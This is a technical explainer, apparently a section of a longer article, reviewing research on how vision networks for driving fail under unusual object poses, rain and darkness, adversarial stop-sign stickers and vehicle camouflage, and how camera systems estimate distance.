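Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, measured how an object's pose affects recognition when everything else is held fixed. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects that a car might encounter, such as a school bus, a taxi and a traffic light, against a plain background. They then tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, on the pictures. It correctly named 83 per cent of the objects shown from ordinary viewpoints, compared with 77 per cent for real ImageNet photographs, so the use of artificial pictures was not the main difficulty.

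Next they turned each object at random about all three axes and moved it to random positions and distances within the camera's view. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right 3.09 per cent of the time.

The 3 per cent figure covers every geometrically possible pose, including upside-down buses and buses too close to fit in the frame. Objects in traffic appear in a much narrower range of poses, so the figure is not a success rate for roads. A second test is more relevant. It started from poses that the classifier had recognised and changed one aspect of the pose to a new random value. Turning the object about its vertical axis, as a car does at a junction, caused an error in 69 per cent of cases. Tilting it forwards or backwards caused one in 83 per cent, and shifting it sideways in 42 per cent.

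Among 100 random changes to each starting pose, the smallest that caused an error was typically about 10 degrees for a turn and 8 degrees for a pitch. A sideways shift of two pixels could also cause an error. Most changes of that size caused none, but in some starting poses, as with the faded sign, the correct label evidently scored only slightly higher than the next one.

Other networks made similar errors. The researchers took poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with at least 90 per cent confidence and gave them to two other classifiers trained on the same photographs. Both misclassified more than 99 per cent of them, though usually with a different wrong label. The researchers also tested YOLOv3, a detector trained on another collection of photographs, on poses of the 13 objects that were among its classes. It misclassified 75.5 per cent of those poses. A shared gap in the training photographs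 would explain much of this, because people usually photograph a bus from the side or the front and rarely from underneath.

When Alcorn and colleagues added the missing poses to the training pictures for AlexNet, an older classifier, it improved mainly on the objects it had seen in those poses. On random poses of those 30 objects, its error rate fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent. AlexNet had learned very little about how turning an object changes its appearance in general. Thirty objects is a small number, and the researchers leave open whether many more would have helped.

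In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 more recent classifiers on 17 objects. Every network was less accurate when the objects were not upright, by 29.5 per cent on average, and accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees. A very large network trained on 300 million images had the smallest loss, 14.5 per cent. Another group of networks trained on 3.6 billion images did no better, so the amount of data was not the only factor. Unlike that group, the best network had also been trained on rotated and skewed copies of its images.

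Abbas and Deny also rotated objects about all three axes and changed their size at the same time, and the best network's accuracy fell to 75 per cent. For most networks, accuracy after both changes was close to the product of the accuracies after each change alone. A network that gets 80 per cent right after a rotation and 70 per cent after a change of size would get about 56 per cent right after both. If the same rule holds on a road, an overturned lorry that looks small in the distance is harder to recognise than one that is only overturned or only far away.

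The networks did better on real footage. On videos people filmed while walking around household and street objects, average accuracy was only 5.2 per cent lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Someone walking around a bicycle sees its front, sides and back but not its underside, which is closer to what a car's cameras usually see.

### People and newer models

People recognise rotated objects much more reliably than vision networks do when they have unlimited time to look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and networks the same pictures of 51 objects, with two names to choose from for each, so guessing would score 50 per cent. With as much time as they wanted, people identified 98.9 per cent of the rotated objects correctly. Five leading vision networks averaged 99.6 per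 cent on upright objects but only 67.1 per cent on rotated ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the researchers chose almost half of the rotated pictures because EfficientNet, another network, had misidentified them. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised, the five networks averaged 80.0 per cent, while people were still nearly perfect.

People needed time to recognise rotated objects. When an object appeared for only 40 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, they scored 69.8 per cent, about the same as the networks. After 150 milliseconds they scored 88.4 per cent. A network of this type does a fixed amount of calculation on each picture, so showing it the same picture for longer does not help.

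However, the hurried people and the networks made different mistakes. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches, but most people recognised it from its overall structure. Most people missed a jellyfish whose outline resembled a lampshade, but the networks recognised it from its markings. This explanation is the researchers' interpretation of a few examples, though it agrees with the dependence on local shape that Burgert and colleagues measured.

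Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 62.5 per cent of the rotated objects right, GPT-4o 84.8 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7 per cent, which is close to the human score. Neural networks can therefore recognise objects in unusual poses, though nobody outside Google can say whether Gemini's design or its training data made the difference. A system in a car, however, has to process each frame in a few hundredths of a second.

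Those models date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since. Research on the newer ones mostly tests reasoning about rotation instead of object naming. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that vision-language models named the object in a picture almost perfectly but were much worse at judging whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine openly available models detected that an object had turned in 84.2 per cent of cases. They were right about roughly how far it had turned in only 39.2 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent for people and 33.3 per cent for guessing.

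Models also still struggle to recognise a place from a different viewpoint. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested fourteen open models on scenes viewed from at least 45 degrees to one side, and none scored above 31 per cent, when guessing would score 25. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39 per cent when the wrong answers were close to the right one and 85 per cent when they were well separated. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested networks that supply features to other systems, and found that performance generally fell as the view moved away from the reference pictures. DINOv3 and CLIP held up better than SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP.

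These tests do not repeat the naming task with strangely posed objects, so they can't show whether today's models would match Gemini 1.5's result. They do suggest that a model can name a turned object without working out how it has turned. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) points to a possible reason. In a layer-by-layer comparison of several networks, the middle layers did better on rotation puzzles than the final ones. Some information about an object's orientation seems to be present inside the network but to become less usable near the output.

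### Rain and darkness on a test road

Light and weather change the picture without changing the object. Alcorn and colleagues rendered objects in bright, medium and dark settings, and accuracy typically differed by only about 2.3 percentage points between the most different settings. This small difference is weak evidence that lighting matters little, because the classifier was already wrong about 97 per cent of the time in random poses, so its accuracy could not fall much further in poor light.

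For *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test on a road in Virginia where towers produce artificial rain. A car with a forward-facing camera recorded a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian at distances from about 4 to 250 metres, in clear daylight, in rainy daylight, and on rainy nights with and without streetlights. The researchers then ran five general-purpose detectors on the pictures without any extra training.

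For each picture, they multiplied the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and a hand-drawn one. They then found the greatest distance at which this product was likely to stay above a chosen threshold. They averaged that distance over many thresholds to get one figure, in metres, for each detector and condition. These are the figures for the red car.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
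|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

At 108 km/h, a car covers 104.9 metres in 3.5 seconds, 57.2 metres in 1.9 seconds and 3.8 metres in about an eighth of a second. Deformable DETR had the longest detection range on a clear day, but an engineer who chose it for that reason would have had by far the shortest range on a rainy night. GLIP went from the shortest range to the longest.

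The dummy pedestrian was harder to detect than the car in every case but one, Deformable DETR on a rainy night, where both distances were under 5 metres. No detector reached 28 metres on a clear day, and on a rainy night the distances ranged from 4.6 to 24.2 metres. Streetlights increased the detection distance for the car in four of the five detectors but reduced it for the pedestrian in all five. The researchers do not explain this, but it shows that more light does not always make an object easier to detect.

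Several features of the test limit its conclusions. It included no dry night, so it can't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain. The paper gives the rain as 64 millimetres an hour in one place and as 20 and 40 in another. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry, and a pilot test had shown that the poncho made the dummy easier to see. The test used only one car and one dummy, with none of the glare, flashing emergency lights or reflective clothing of a real road.

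Rain and darkness also make the scene look unlike the training pictures and remove information from the image. A dark coat at 100 metres, for example, may leave no usable contrast. More training pictures of wet nights could help with the unfamiliar look but not with the missing information. The large differences between detectors on identical pictures suggest that unfamiliarity, or at least something in the networks, was part of the trouble. At the distances where GLIP found the car, the picture must have still contained enough information to find it.

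### Why a computed pattern can be subtle

An adversarial pattern is a surface pattern that someone has computed to make a network err. It can work with much less visible change than fading, rotation or rain, which occur independently of the network's weights.

Suppose, for simplicity, that one class's lead over another is a weighted sum of pixel values. An image of 336 by 336 pixels contains 338,688 of these values. Suppose also that each weight is either 0.001 or -0.001, with some of each, and that every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 0.01, which is too little for most people to notice.

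If the changes go up and down at random, most of their effects cancel, and the lead typically moves by about √338,688 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.006. If each change goes in the direction that reduces the lead, their effects add up, and the lead falls by 338,688 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 3.4. That is nearly 600 times the effect of random changes of the same size, and about four times the faded stop sign's lead of 0.8.

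The advantage of an aligned change over a random one grows with the number of pixels, because aligned effects add up in proportion to that number and random ones only in proportion to its square root. For small changes, a real network behaves approximately like a weighted sum of pixels, with the gradient of the score in place of the weights. An ordinary change such as fading lines up with that gradient only partly and by accident, so it usually has to be large and plainly visible to have the same effect as an aligned change.

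This precision is hard to keep on a real surface. When a car halves its distance from a sign, the sign doubles in width and height in the image, and each spot on it falls on different pixels. From far away, a single pixel averages over many spots, so fine variations disappear. Viewing the sign at an angle squeezes the pattern, and sun, shade and the camera's exposure alter its colours. Each of these disturbs the match between the small changes and the gradient, so the combined effect of the changes shrinks towards that of random ones.

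For this reason, Alcorn and colleagues doubt that patterns computed pixel by pixel transfer well to the real world, where camera, light, traffic and weather all vary. To work on a road, a pattern has to push the score the same way at many distances, angles and levels of light. That rules out most of the tiny changes that work on a single fixed image, and the changes that remain tend to be coarser and easier to see. However, Alcorn and colleagues cite earlier work by Athalye and others, who computed surface textures that misled a classifier over a wide range of views, and researchers have since worked on road signs and whole vehicles.

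An unusual pose can cause an error without such precision. Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would make Inception-v3 give a particular wrong label, chosen from the 50 most common errors for each object. The median success rate was 78 per cent when they tried poses at random and 92 per cent when they followed an estimate of the gradient.

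## How do classifiers and detectors fail differently?

The last layer of a network produces scores, and a further step turns them into an answer. Classifiers and detectors differ in this step, so a classifier can label a faded stop sign as a speed-limit sign, while a detector can miss the same sign altogether.

### The same scores, two answers

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the formula shown earlier for a traffic light, which is called the softmax. With only two classes, the result depends on nothing but the difference between the scores. If s is the score for "stop sign" and v the score for "speed-limit sign", then

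p(stop sign) = 1 / (1 + e^(v − s))

In the invented example, the faded and partly covered sign keeps its label. The classifier labels the sign in slightly worse condition a speed-limit sign, with a probability of 0.55, because it must return one of its labels.

Many detectors convert the score of each class separately, using a function called the sigmoid. Suppose that the detector first subtracts 4 from each score:

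confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − score))

A score of 4 gives a confidence of 0.5. The 4, like the other numbers, is invented. It sets how much evidence an image region needs before the detector reports an object there. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector gives the following results for the three signs.

| Sign | Scores (stop, speed limit) | Classifier's label | Detector's confidences (stop, speed limit) | Detector's output |
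|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.6, 1.0 | Stop sign, 0.9995 | 0.99, 0.05 | Stop sign |
| Faded and partly covered | 3.8, 3.0 | Stop sign, 0.69 | 0.45, 0.27 | Nothing |
| Slightly worse | 3.1, 3.3 | Speed-limit sign, 0.55 | 0.29, 0.33 | Nothing |

The detector misses a sign that the classifier names correctly. On the slightly worse sign, it avoids the wrong label but loses the sign.

Subtracting 4 from both scores would not change the softmax output, because the gap between them would stay the same. A change that weakens every feature is therefore more dangerous to a detector than to a classifier. If thick haze reduces all three features of the clean sign to 40 per cent of their strength, the scores fall to 3.44 and 0.4. The classifier still labels the sign correctly with a probability of 0.95, but the detector's confidence is only 0.36, so it reports nothing.

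The threshold also affects which kind of error appears. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector again reports the faded sign as a stop sign, but it reports the slightly worse one as a speed-limit sign. The scores are the same, but the second sign has changed from a missed detection to a wrong label. An engineer who counts only one of the two errors could therefore seem to improve a detector just by moving its threshold.

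In a modular pipeline, the later stages receive no information about an object whose confidence is below the threshold. In an end-to-end system, the features of a sign with a confidence of 0.45 may still influence the steering, even if the system displays no box around it.

### Candidate boxes and the background answer

A detector must also locate objects in the image. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions, then classifies them and refines their boxes. The open-vocabulary detectors described earlier have the same two-stage design.

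Most proposed regions contain only road, sky or parts of buildings, so the classifying head has an extra label, "background", which means "none of these" and which an ordinary classifier lacks. Suppose background always has a score of 4 in the example. A softmax over the three labels then gives the faded sign 0.46 for background, 0.37 for stop sign and 0.17 for speed-limit sign. For the slightly worse sign, background rises to 0.53. Background has the highest probability both times, so the detector again misses both signs. In a real network, the background score would vary with the contents of the region.

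Other detectors work in a single stage. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes one of them, YOLO v2, which divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, giving 1,805 candidate boxes per frame. Each box comes with four numbers for position and size, a box confidence (the probability that it contains any object) and a probability for each of 80 classes. The detector multiplies the box confidence by the highest class probability and discards the box if the product is below the threshold.

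An object can fail this test in two ways. A box confidence of 0.3 and a class probability of 0.9 multiply to 0.27. Here the network has little evidence of an object, but assigns a high probability to one class if an object is there. A box confidence of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.3 also give 0.27, but this time the network has strong evidence of an object and divides the probability among several classes. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports neither, so it can leave out an obstacle in plain view just because the obstacle resembles several things equally.

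Neighbouring boxes often surround the same object, and the detector has to reduce them to one. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 60 by 60 pixels are offset horizontally by 10 pixels, they share 3,000 pixels and cover 4,200, so the overlap is 0.71. A procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others that overlap it heavily. This removes duplicates, but when two pedestrians walk close together, their boxes may overlap enough for the detector to delete one and miss that person.

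### Many chances to find, misplace or invent an object

Having many candidate regions usually helps a detector find objects. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) point out in *ShapeShifter* that several proposed regions of different sizes and shapes can cover a single object, so a pattern has to mislead the detector in all of them. The detector needs only one good region to report the object. If ten regions covered it and each independently had a 50% chance of failing, all ten would fail in about one frame in a thousand.

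A detector's boxes around the same object contain mostly the same pixels, so their scores are far from independent. Fading that lowers the score in one box will probably lower it in the others. The extra boxes help most with an awkward crop or a small obstruction, and least when the whole surface has changed. Later frames also give the detector more chances to recognise a faded sign, but the sign will still be faded in them.

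With so many candidates, a detector also has many chances to report something that isn't there. If one box in 10,000 crossed the threshold by mistake, 1,805 boxes a frame at 36 frames a second would produce about 6.5 false objects every second.

A detector can also put the right label in the wrong place. Researchers commonly accept a box as correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn one is at least 0.5. A box of the right size still passes if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, which is 20 pixels for a sign 60 pixels wide. A detector can therefore do well on such a test without locating objects precisely.

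A classifier that receives a crop of a sign can be wrong only by misnaming it. A detector can also miss the sign, misplace it or report a second sign that does not exist. A result from one kind of network may not carry over to the other, which was the subject of a 2017 dispute about stop signs.

### Stop signs that misled a classifier

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained a classifier to distinguish 17 common American road signs, and it labelled 91 per cent of its test images correctly. They then put black and white stickers with an adversarial pattern on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs.

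The researchers then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour, and gave every tenth frame to the classifier. It returned the same wrong label in 84.8 per cent of those frames. It had labelled a clean stop sign correctly in every sampled frame, so the stickers were responsible. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, labelled a stop sign with stickers "Speed Limit 80" in 80 per cent of the photographs, and the stickers caused it to mislabel the sign in 87.5 per cent of the drive-by frames.

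The classifier's probabilities show how much the forced choice contributed to its errors. "Speed Limit 45" was the top label in all 15 photographs, with probabilities from 0.37 to 0.79. In four of them the probability was below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed the wrong label but not restored the right one. The researchers also altered the arrow on a right-turn sign. From one position, the classifier labelled that sign "stop" with a probability of 0.13, the same as "yield" to two decimal places.

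The researchers cropped each image by hand to match the ones they had used to compute the pattern, so the classifier never had to find the sign in the scene. When they used looser, partly random crops, the first classifier gave the intended wrong label 70 per cent of the time, and the second 60 per cent.

### The same signs in front of detectors

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from that work. Both detectors found the altered sign in every picture tested. In the videos, they found altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. YOLO had more trouble with small, distant signs, altered or not. Lu and colleagues presented example frames and videos instead of detection rates, and considered the effect too strong to need a statistical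 test.

One of several proposed reasons for the difference is cropping. A sign that is far away fills few pixels, and one that the camera views from the side looks narrow. Cropping closely around the sign and resizing the crop to a standard square removes most of these differences, so the pattern reaches the classifier at nearly the same position and size every time. On this view, the classifier experiment had not shown that a pattern could work across the distances and angles of a real approach.

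A detector's own boxes are less exact. A sign may sit to the left in one box and low in the next, so a pattern has to work at many positions. The classifier also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each prediction in the YOLO version that Lu and colleagues describe uses at least 64 by 64, or at least four times as many pixels. They suggested that a pattern may need to change fewer pixels to confuse a network with a low-resolution input.

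Their last reason was that YOLO uses pixels from outside a box to decide what is in it, and a close crop removes context such as the post, the roadside and the sky. Some of the same researchers had found evidence for this in July, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They gave YOLO 100 photographs of ordinary stop signs, taken from a car. It detected 30 per cent of the signs in the full photographs but only 11 per cent after the researchers cropped closely around them. When they printed the crops and photographed the prints from half a metre away against a normal background, it detected 65 per cent.

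These numbers are consistent with the idea that surroundings help, but they don't isolate that effect, because cropping also makes the sign fill the whole image, an unusual size for an object in a detector's training pictures. The photographs of the prints changed both the background and the size again.

The looser crops in the classifier experiment test the cropping argument more directly, and the results support only part of it. The intended wrong label became less common, but the classifiers still gave some wrong label 90 and 100 per cent of the time. Imprecise boxes can therefore prevent an attacker from making a stop sign pass for one particular other sign, without making recognition reliable.

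Much of the October result also has a simpler explanation. The patterns had been designed for two small road-sign classifiers, while YOLO and Faster R-CNN were different networks trained on different pictures. Both detectors had learned from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. Those classes include stop signs but no speed-limit signs, so the detectors could not have produced "Speed Limit 45". The experiment shows that these signs did not affect these detectors, but it can't show how much of the protection came from searching for boxes rather than from the change of network.

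The July study had tested patterns designed for YOLO itself. At half a metre, YOLO detected 29 per cent of the prints with one kind of pattern, compared with 65 per cent of the plain prints. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 27 and 28 per cent. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the effect, which would allow a car to recover by taking a majority vote over many frames. They also attached larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it in a car with a camera. Errors were rare. In one run, YOLO labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest.

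That evidence is weaker than the title suggests. YOLO missed 72 per cent of the plain prints at 1.5 metres, so a pattern had few detections left to disrupt. The researchers had also computed each pattern for a single picture, without allowing for changes in distance or angle, and such patterns are the least likely to work on a road. In October they claimed only that nobody had yet made a sign that could fool a detector, and they called the search for one an important technical challenge.

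### Signs that detectors missed

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), members of the same group, met that challenge in December with *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They designed three patterns to fool detectors across many views of a stop sign. When they digitally inserted the patterns into video, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 110 frames with the first pattern, 10 of 110 with the second and 1 of 40 with the third.

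Printed versions were much less effective. The researchers attached each to a real sign, drove past it and compared it with an ordinary sign nearby. Faster R-CNN detected the first altered sign in 65 per cent of frames and the ordinary sign in 58 per cent. For the second pattern, it detected the altered sign in 43 per cent and the ordinary one in 48 per cent. Only the third pattern, by far the most conspicuous, made a large difference, with the altered sign detected in 37 per cent of frames and the ordinary one in 74 per cent.

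The comparison favoured the altered signs because they were 30 inches across and the ordinary ones only 20. A larger sign is easier to detect from far away, so the first two results do not prove that those patterns were harmless.

Much of the third pattern's effect depended on the background. With trees behind it, Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 17 per cent of frames and the ordinary one in 92 per cent. Against the sky, the figures were 49 and 63 per cent, and when the altered sign was also close to the camera, the detector found it 94 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that poor contrast with the trees may have contributed. Chen and colleagues go further, saying that even people found the sign hard to see. Some of this failure was therefore probably ordinary camouflage.

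Small patches on part of a sign rarely worked in the December tests. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues had more success with a poster that covered the whole sign and with a pair of rectangular stickers. They designed these to fool YOLO v2, filmed them for several seconds indoors and outdoors, and also tested Faster R-CNN on the same kinds of footage. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector detected no stop sign.

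| | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 63.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9 | 40.2 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

These rates are high for YOLO, whose threshold was only 0.1, so it must have given the missed signs very low confidence. Faster R-CNN had a threshold of 0.8, so it would discard even a sign with a confidence of 0.75. Because the thresholds differ, the two rows are not a fair comparison of the detectors. The results also don't include a rate for an ordinary sign filmed in the same way, so some of the misses may be unrelated to the pattern.

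Filming began 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about two thirds of a second, so the videos leave out most of the approach, when the car would need to start braking. The researchers noticed that the pattern stopped working when long distances, poor light or sharp angles blurred it but left the sign's shape, general colour and lettering visible. A detector might therefore find such a sign from far away and lose it up close.

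The same team also made a detector report objects that were not there, whereas a classifier can only give a wrong label to what it is shown. When they put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames, depending on the video. These results were preliminary and sensitive to the stickers' size and surroundings and to camera movement.

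### Missed more often than misnamed

Chen and colleagues ran the most informative of the early road tests, because they kept a real stop sign beside each altered one and counted each type of error separately. They designed one pattern to make the detector label the sign "person", one to make it label the sign "sports ball" and one to cause any error. They drove towards the signs in a car park at 5 to 15 miles an hour, starting about 200 feet away, and ran Faster R-CNN on every frame with a confidence threshold of 0.3.

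| Intended error | Frames | Labelled "stop sign" | Given another label | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector found the real sign in every frame of all three videos, so distance, light and camera quality cannot explain the errors. It detected the altered signs correctly in 1 of 1,217 frames, mislabelled them in 29 per cent and missed them in 71 per cent. Even the two patterns designed to produce a particular wrong label caused more misses than wrong labels.

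The balance between misnamed and missed signs was different in photographs taken indoors, 5 to 40 feet from the sign. With the "person" pattern on the sign, the detector labelled it "person" in 13 of 15 photographs, missed it in one and identified it correctly in one. But four of those 13 labels had a confidence below the more usual threshold of 0.5, which would have turned them into misses too, much as the slightly worse sign in the invented example goes from misnamed to missed.

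If a detector labels a stop sign "person", the later stages of the driving system still receive a detection of an object at the roadside, but they receive nothing at that position if the detector misses the sign.

The effect of these patterns also depended heavily on the network. Chen and colleagues gave the indoor photographs to seven other detectors trained on the same collection. With the pattern that could cause any error, six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" pattern worked better on some detectors. One found a stop sign in only one photograph, but another found it in all 15. This supports the view that changing the network accounted for much of the October result.

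The experiments of 2017 and 2018 show that searching for boxes does not make a detector immune to being fooled, though it seems to make fooling it harder. Lu and colleagues found that tiny changes could defeat a detector on one fixed picture, but patterns that worked across views had to be large and obvious. They took this as a sign that predicting boxes acts as a natural defence. This is a reasonable guess, but changes in distance, angle and light would require larger patterns even if the detector were given perfect boxes.

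There is less evidence about ordinary wear. Chen and colleagues show four stop signs from MS-COCO with foreign lettering, graffiti, stickers or a weather-related covering. Their detector found all four, three with 99 per cent confidence and one with 64 per cent. Four hand-picked pictures from the same dataset as the training images can't establish how often a detector misses worn signs, but they do show that an unusual surface doesn't always cause an error if it wasn't designed to.

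All of these tests used publicly available, general-purpose detectors, not the sign reader of a commercial car. Chen and colleagues doubt that a safety-critical system would use such a detector, since the system would hardly need to detect sports balls.

### Camouflage on whole vehicles

A stop sign is flat and faces the traffic, but a camera may see a car from any side. Researchers who study adversarial patterns on vehicles therefore compute a texture for the car's whole body. They usually test it first in a driving simulator and then on a model car.

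Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, covered a 1:24 scale model with printed stickers. They took about 1,200 pictures of each pattern from all around, at distances of 20 to 50 centimetres and in three levels of light. They scored YOLOv3, an older detector, by average precision, which combines the share of cars a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least 0.5.

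YOLOv3 scored 0.913 on the plain model and 0.284 on the camouflaged one. The pattern worked best in normal light, where the score fell to 0.185, and less well in strong light (0.303) and low light (0.364). One earlier pattern reduced the score to 0.235 in normal light but left it at 0.815 in low light, and another earlier pattern barely worked in any light. A busy, unfamiliar surface is evidently not enough on its own to hide a car from YOLOv3.

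The researchers had designed their pattern for YOLOv3, and two other detectors, DINO and GLIP, performed far better against it in the simulator. The researchers class both as foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad collections of data. GLIP was also one of the five detectors in the artificial-rain test in Virginia.

| Detector | Plain car | Camouflaged car |
|---|---|---|
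| YOLOv3 | 0.525 | 0.023 |
| DINO | 0.899 | 0.742 |
| GLIP | 0.939 | 0.675 |

YOLOv3 failed almost completely to detect the camouflaged car, though it already had trouble with the plain one. DINO's score fell by about a sixth and GLIP's by over a quarter. These smaller proportional drops may reflect better training, or just that the researchers designed the pattern for a different detector.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, tried to remove this dependence on one network by designing a pattern for four detectors at once. They printed it on matte film, put it on a 1:18 model car and photographed the model from various angles and distances. The pattern succeeded in 65.7 per cent of cases against those four detectors. Against detectors not used in the design, it succeeded in 72.8 per cent of cases for convolutional networks and 70.6 per cent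 for vision transformers, a newer type of network that compares patches across the whole image.

So a pattern no longer has to be tailored to the detector it targets, as the stop signs of 2018 did. Surprisingly, the pattern did better against other detectors than against the four it was designed for. Those four may have been harder to mislead, since the researchers had chosen them for their variety rather than their weakness.

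"Success" here means that the detector's confidence in the correct label fell below 0.5. A car with a confidence of 0.49 counts the same as one with no box, but a system with a threshold of 0.3 would still report the first car. The figures of 66 to 73 per cent therefore do not measure how often a car would disappear from every detector's output.

The rates were roughly 9 to 11 percentage points lower on the model than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. The rates could drop further with a full-sized car on a road, but the size of that drop cannot be calculated from the model test.

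A 1:18 scale model has real curves, shadows and reflections, and at one eighteenth of the distance it fills as much of the picture as a real car. But there is almost no air between it and the camera, so the test leaves out the haze and spray that blur a distant vehicle. A printed film may also reflect light differently from metres of dirty painted metal.

The camera's distance and angle matter as well. In the 1:24 test, the camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. A vehicle at 108 km/h covers 12 metres in 0.4 seconds. The camera looked down on the model at angles of 30 and 60 degrees, which is closer to the view from a footbridge than from behind a windscreen. Liu and colleagues found in their simulator that most earlier patterns became much less effective when seen from low down and to the side, which is how a driver waiting at a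 junction sees passing traffic.

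## Does judging distance also depend on appearance?

A detector's box shows where an object is in the image, which gives its direction from the camera but not its distance. A camera-only system has to infer distance from other cues. Some cues work only if the network recognises the object, or at least finds its edges. Others are mostly geometric and work without recognising the object, though they fail on some surfaces and in some directions.

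### Size and ground contact

Suppose a car stands 30 metres ahead on a flat road, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An object one metre wide then covers 1,000 pixels at a distance of one metre, 100 pixels at ten metres, and so on. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, give two formulas for estimating distance from one picture. The first uses the object's true size. If a car is 1.8 metres wide and covers 60 pixels, then

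distance = focal length × true width / width in the image = 1,000 × 1.8 / 60 = 30 m

The image shows only that the car is 60 pixels wide. The network has to get the 1.8-metre width from training, so it must recognise the object as a car. If it mistakes the car for a lorry 2.5 metres wide, it will calculate a distance of 41.7 metres instead of 30. The distance can be wrong even when the network correctly recognises a car, because a small car 1.6 metres wide that covers 60 pixels is only 26.7 metres away.

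The other formula uses the point where the object touches the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and sees that point 50 pixels below the horizon, then

distance = focal length × camera height / pixels below the horizon = 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 m

This works for a car, a cow or a fallen wardrobe, because the calculation doesn't use the object's size or name. However, the network has to find the bottom of the object. If it mistakes the top of a car's bumper, 60 centimetres above the road, for the bottom of the car, it measures 30 pixels instead of 50 and calculates a distance of 50 metres. An unusual paint job or a dark, wet road could cause this kind of mistake by hiding one edge and emphasising another.

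The formula also assumes a flat road and a known camera angle. When the car carrying the camera brakes, its nose dips. A dip of one degree moves the whole picture up by about 17 pixels, so a system that doesn't correct for it estimates that the car ahead is 46 metres away.

### Stereo and motion

A stereo pair needs neither the object's size nor its contact with the road. Each camera sees the object from a slightly different position, so the object appears shifted between the two images. If the cameras are 0.35 metres apart and the shift is 11.7 pixels, then

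distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift = 1,000 × 0.35 / 11.7 ≈ 30 m

Measuring the shift is difficult because the software has to find the same spot on the object in both images. On a blank white trailer, one patch looks much like the next. A row of identical railings has several equally good matches, and a window may show the scene behind it or a reflection. Stereo therefore also depends on appearance, but it needs enough distinct detail on the surface rather than a resemblance to the training pictures.

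Stereo also becomes less precise with distance. A one-pixel error in the shift puts the car at 28 or 33 metres instead of 30. At 100 metres, where the shift is 3.5 pixels, the same error gives 78 or 140 metres. Subaru fits stereo cameras to many of its cars, and the next section covers their test results.

A single moving camera can do something similar by comparing frames taken from different places. Nearby objects move across the image faster than distant ones, an effect called motion parallax. Suppose a post stands 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the camera's path. It appears 100 pixels from the centre of the image. After the car drives one metre forward, the post is 29 metres ahead and appears 103.45 pixels from the centre. Its original distance was

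distance = forward movement × new position / shift = 1 × 103.45 / 3.45 ≈ 30 m

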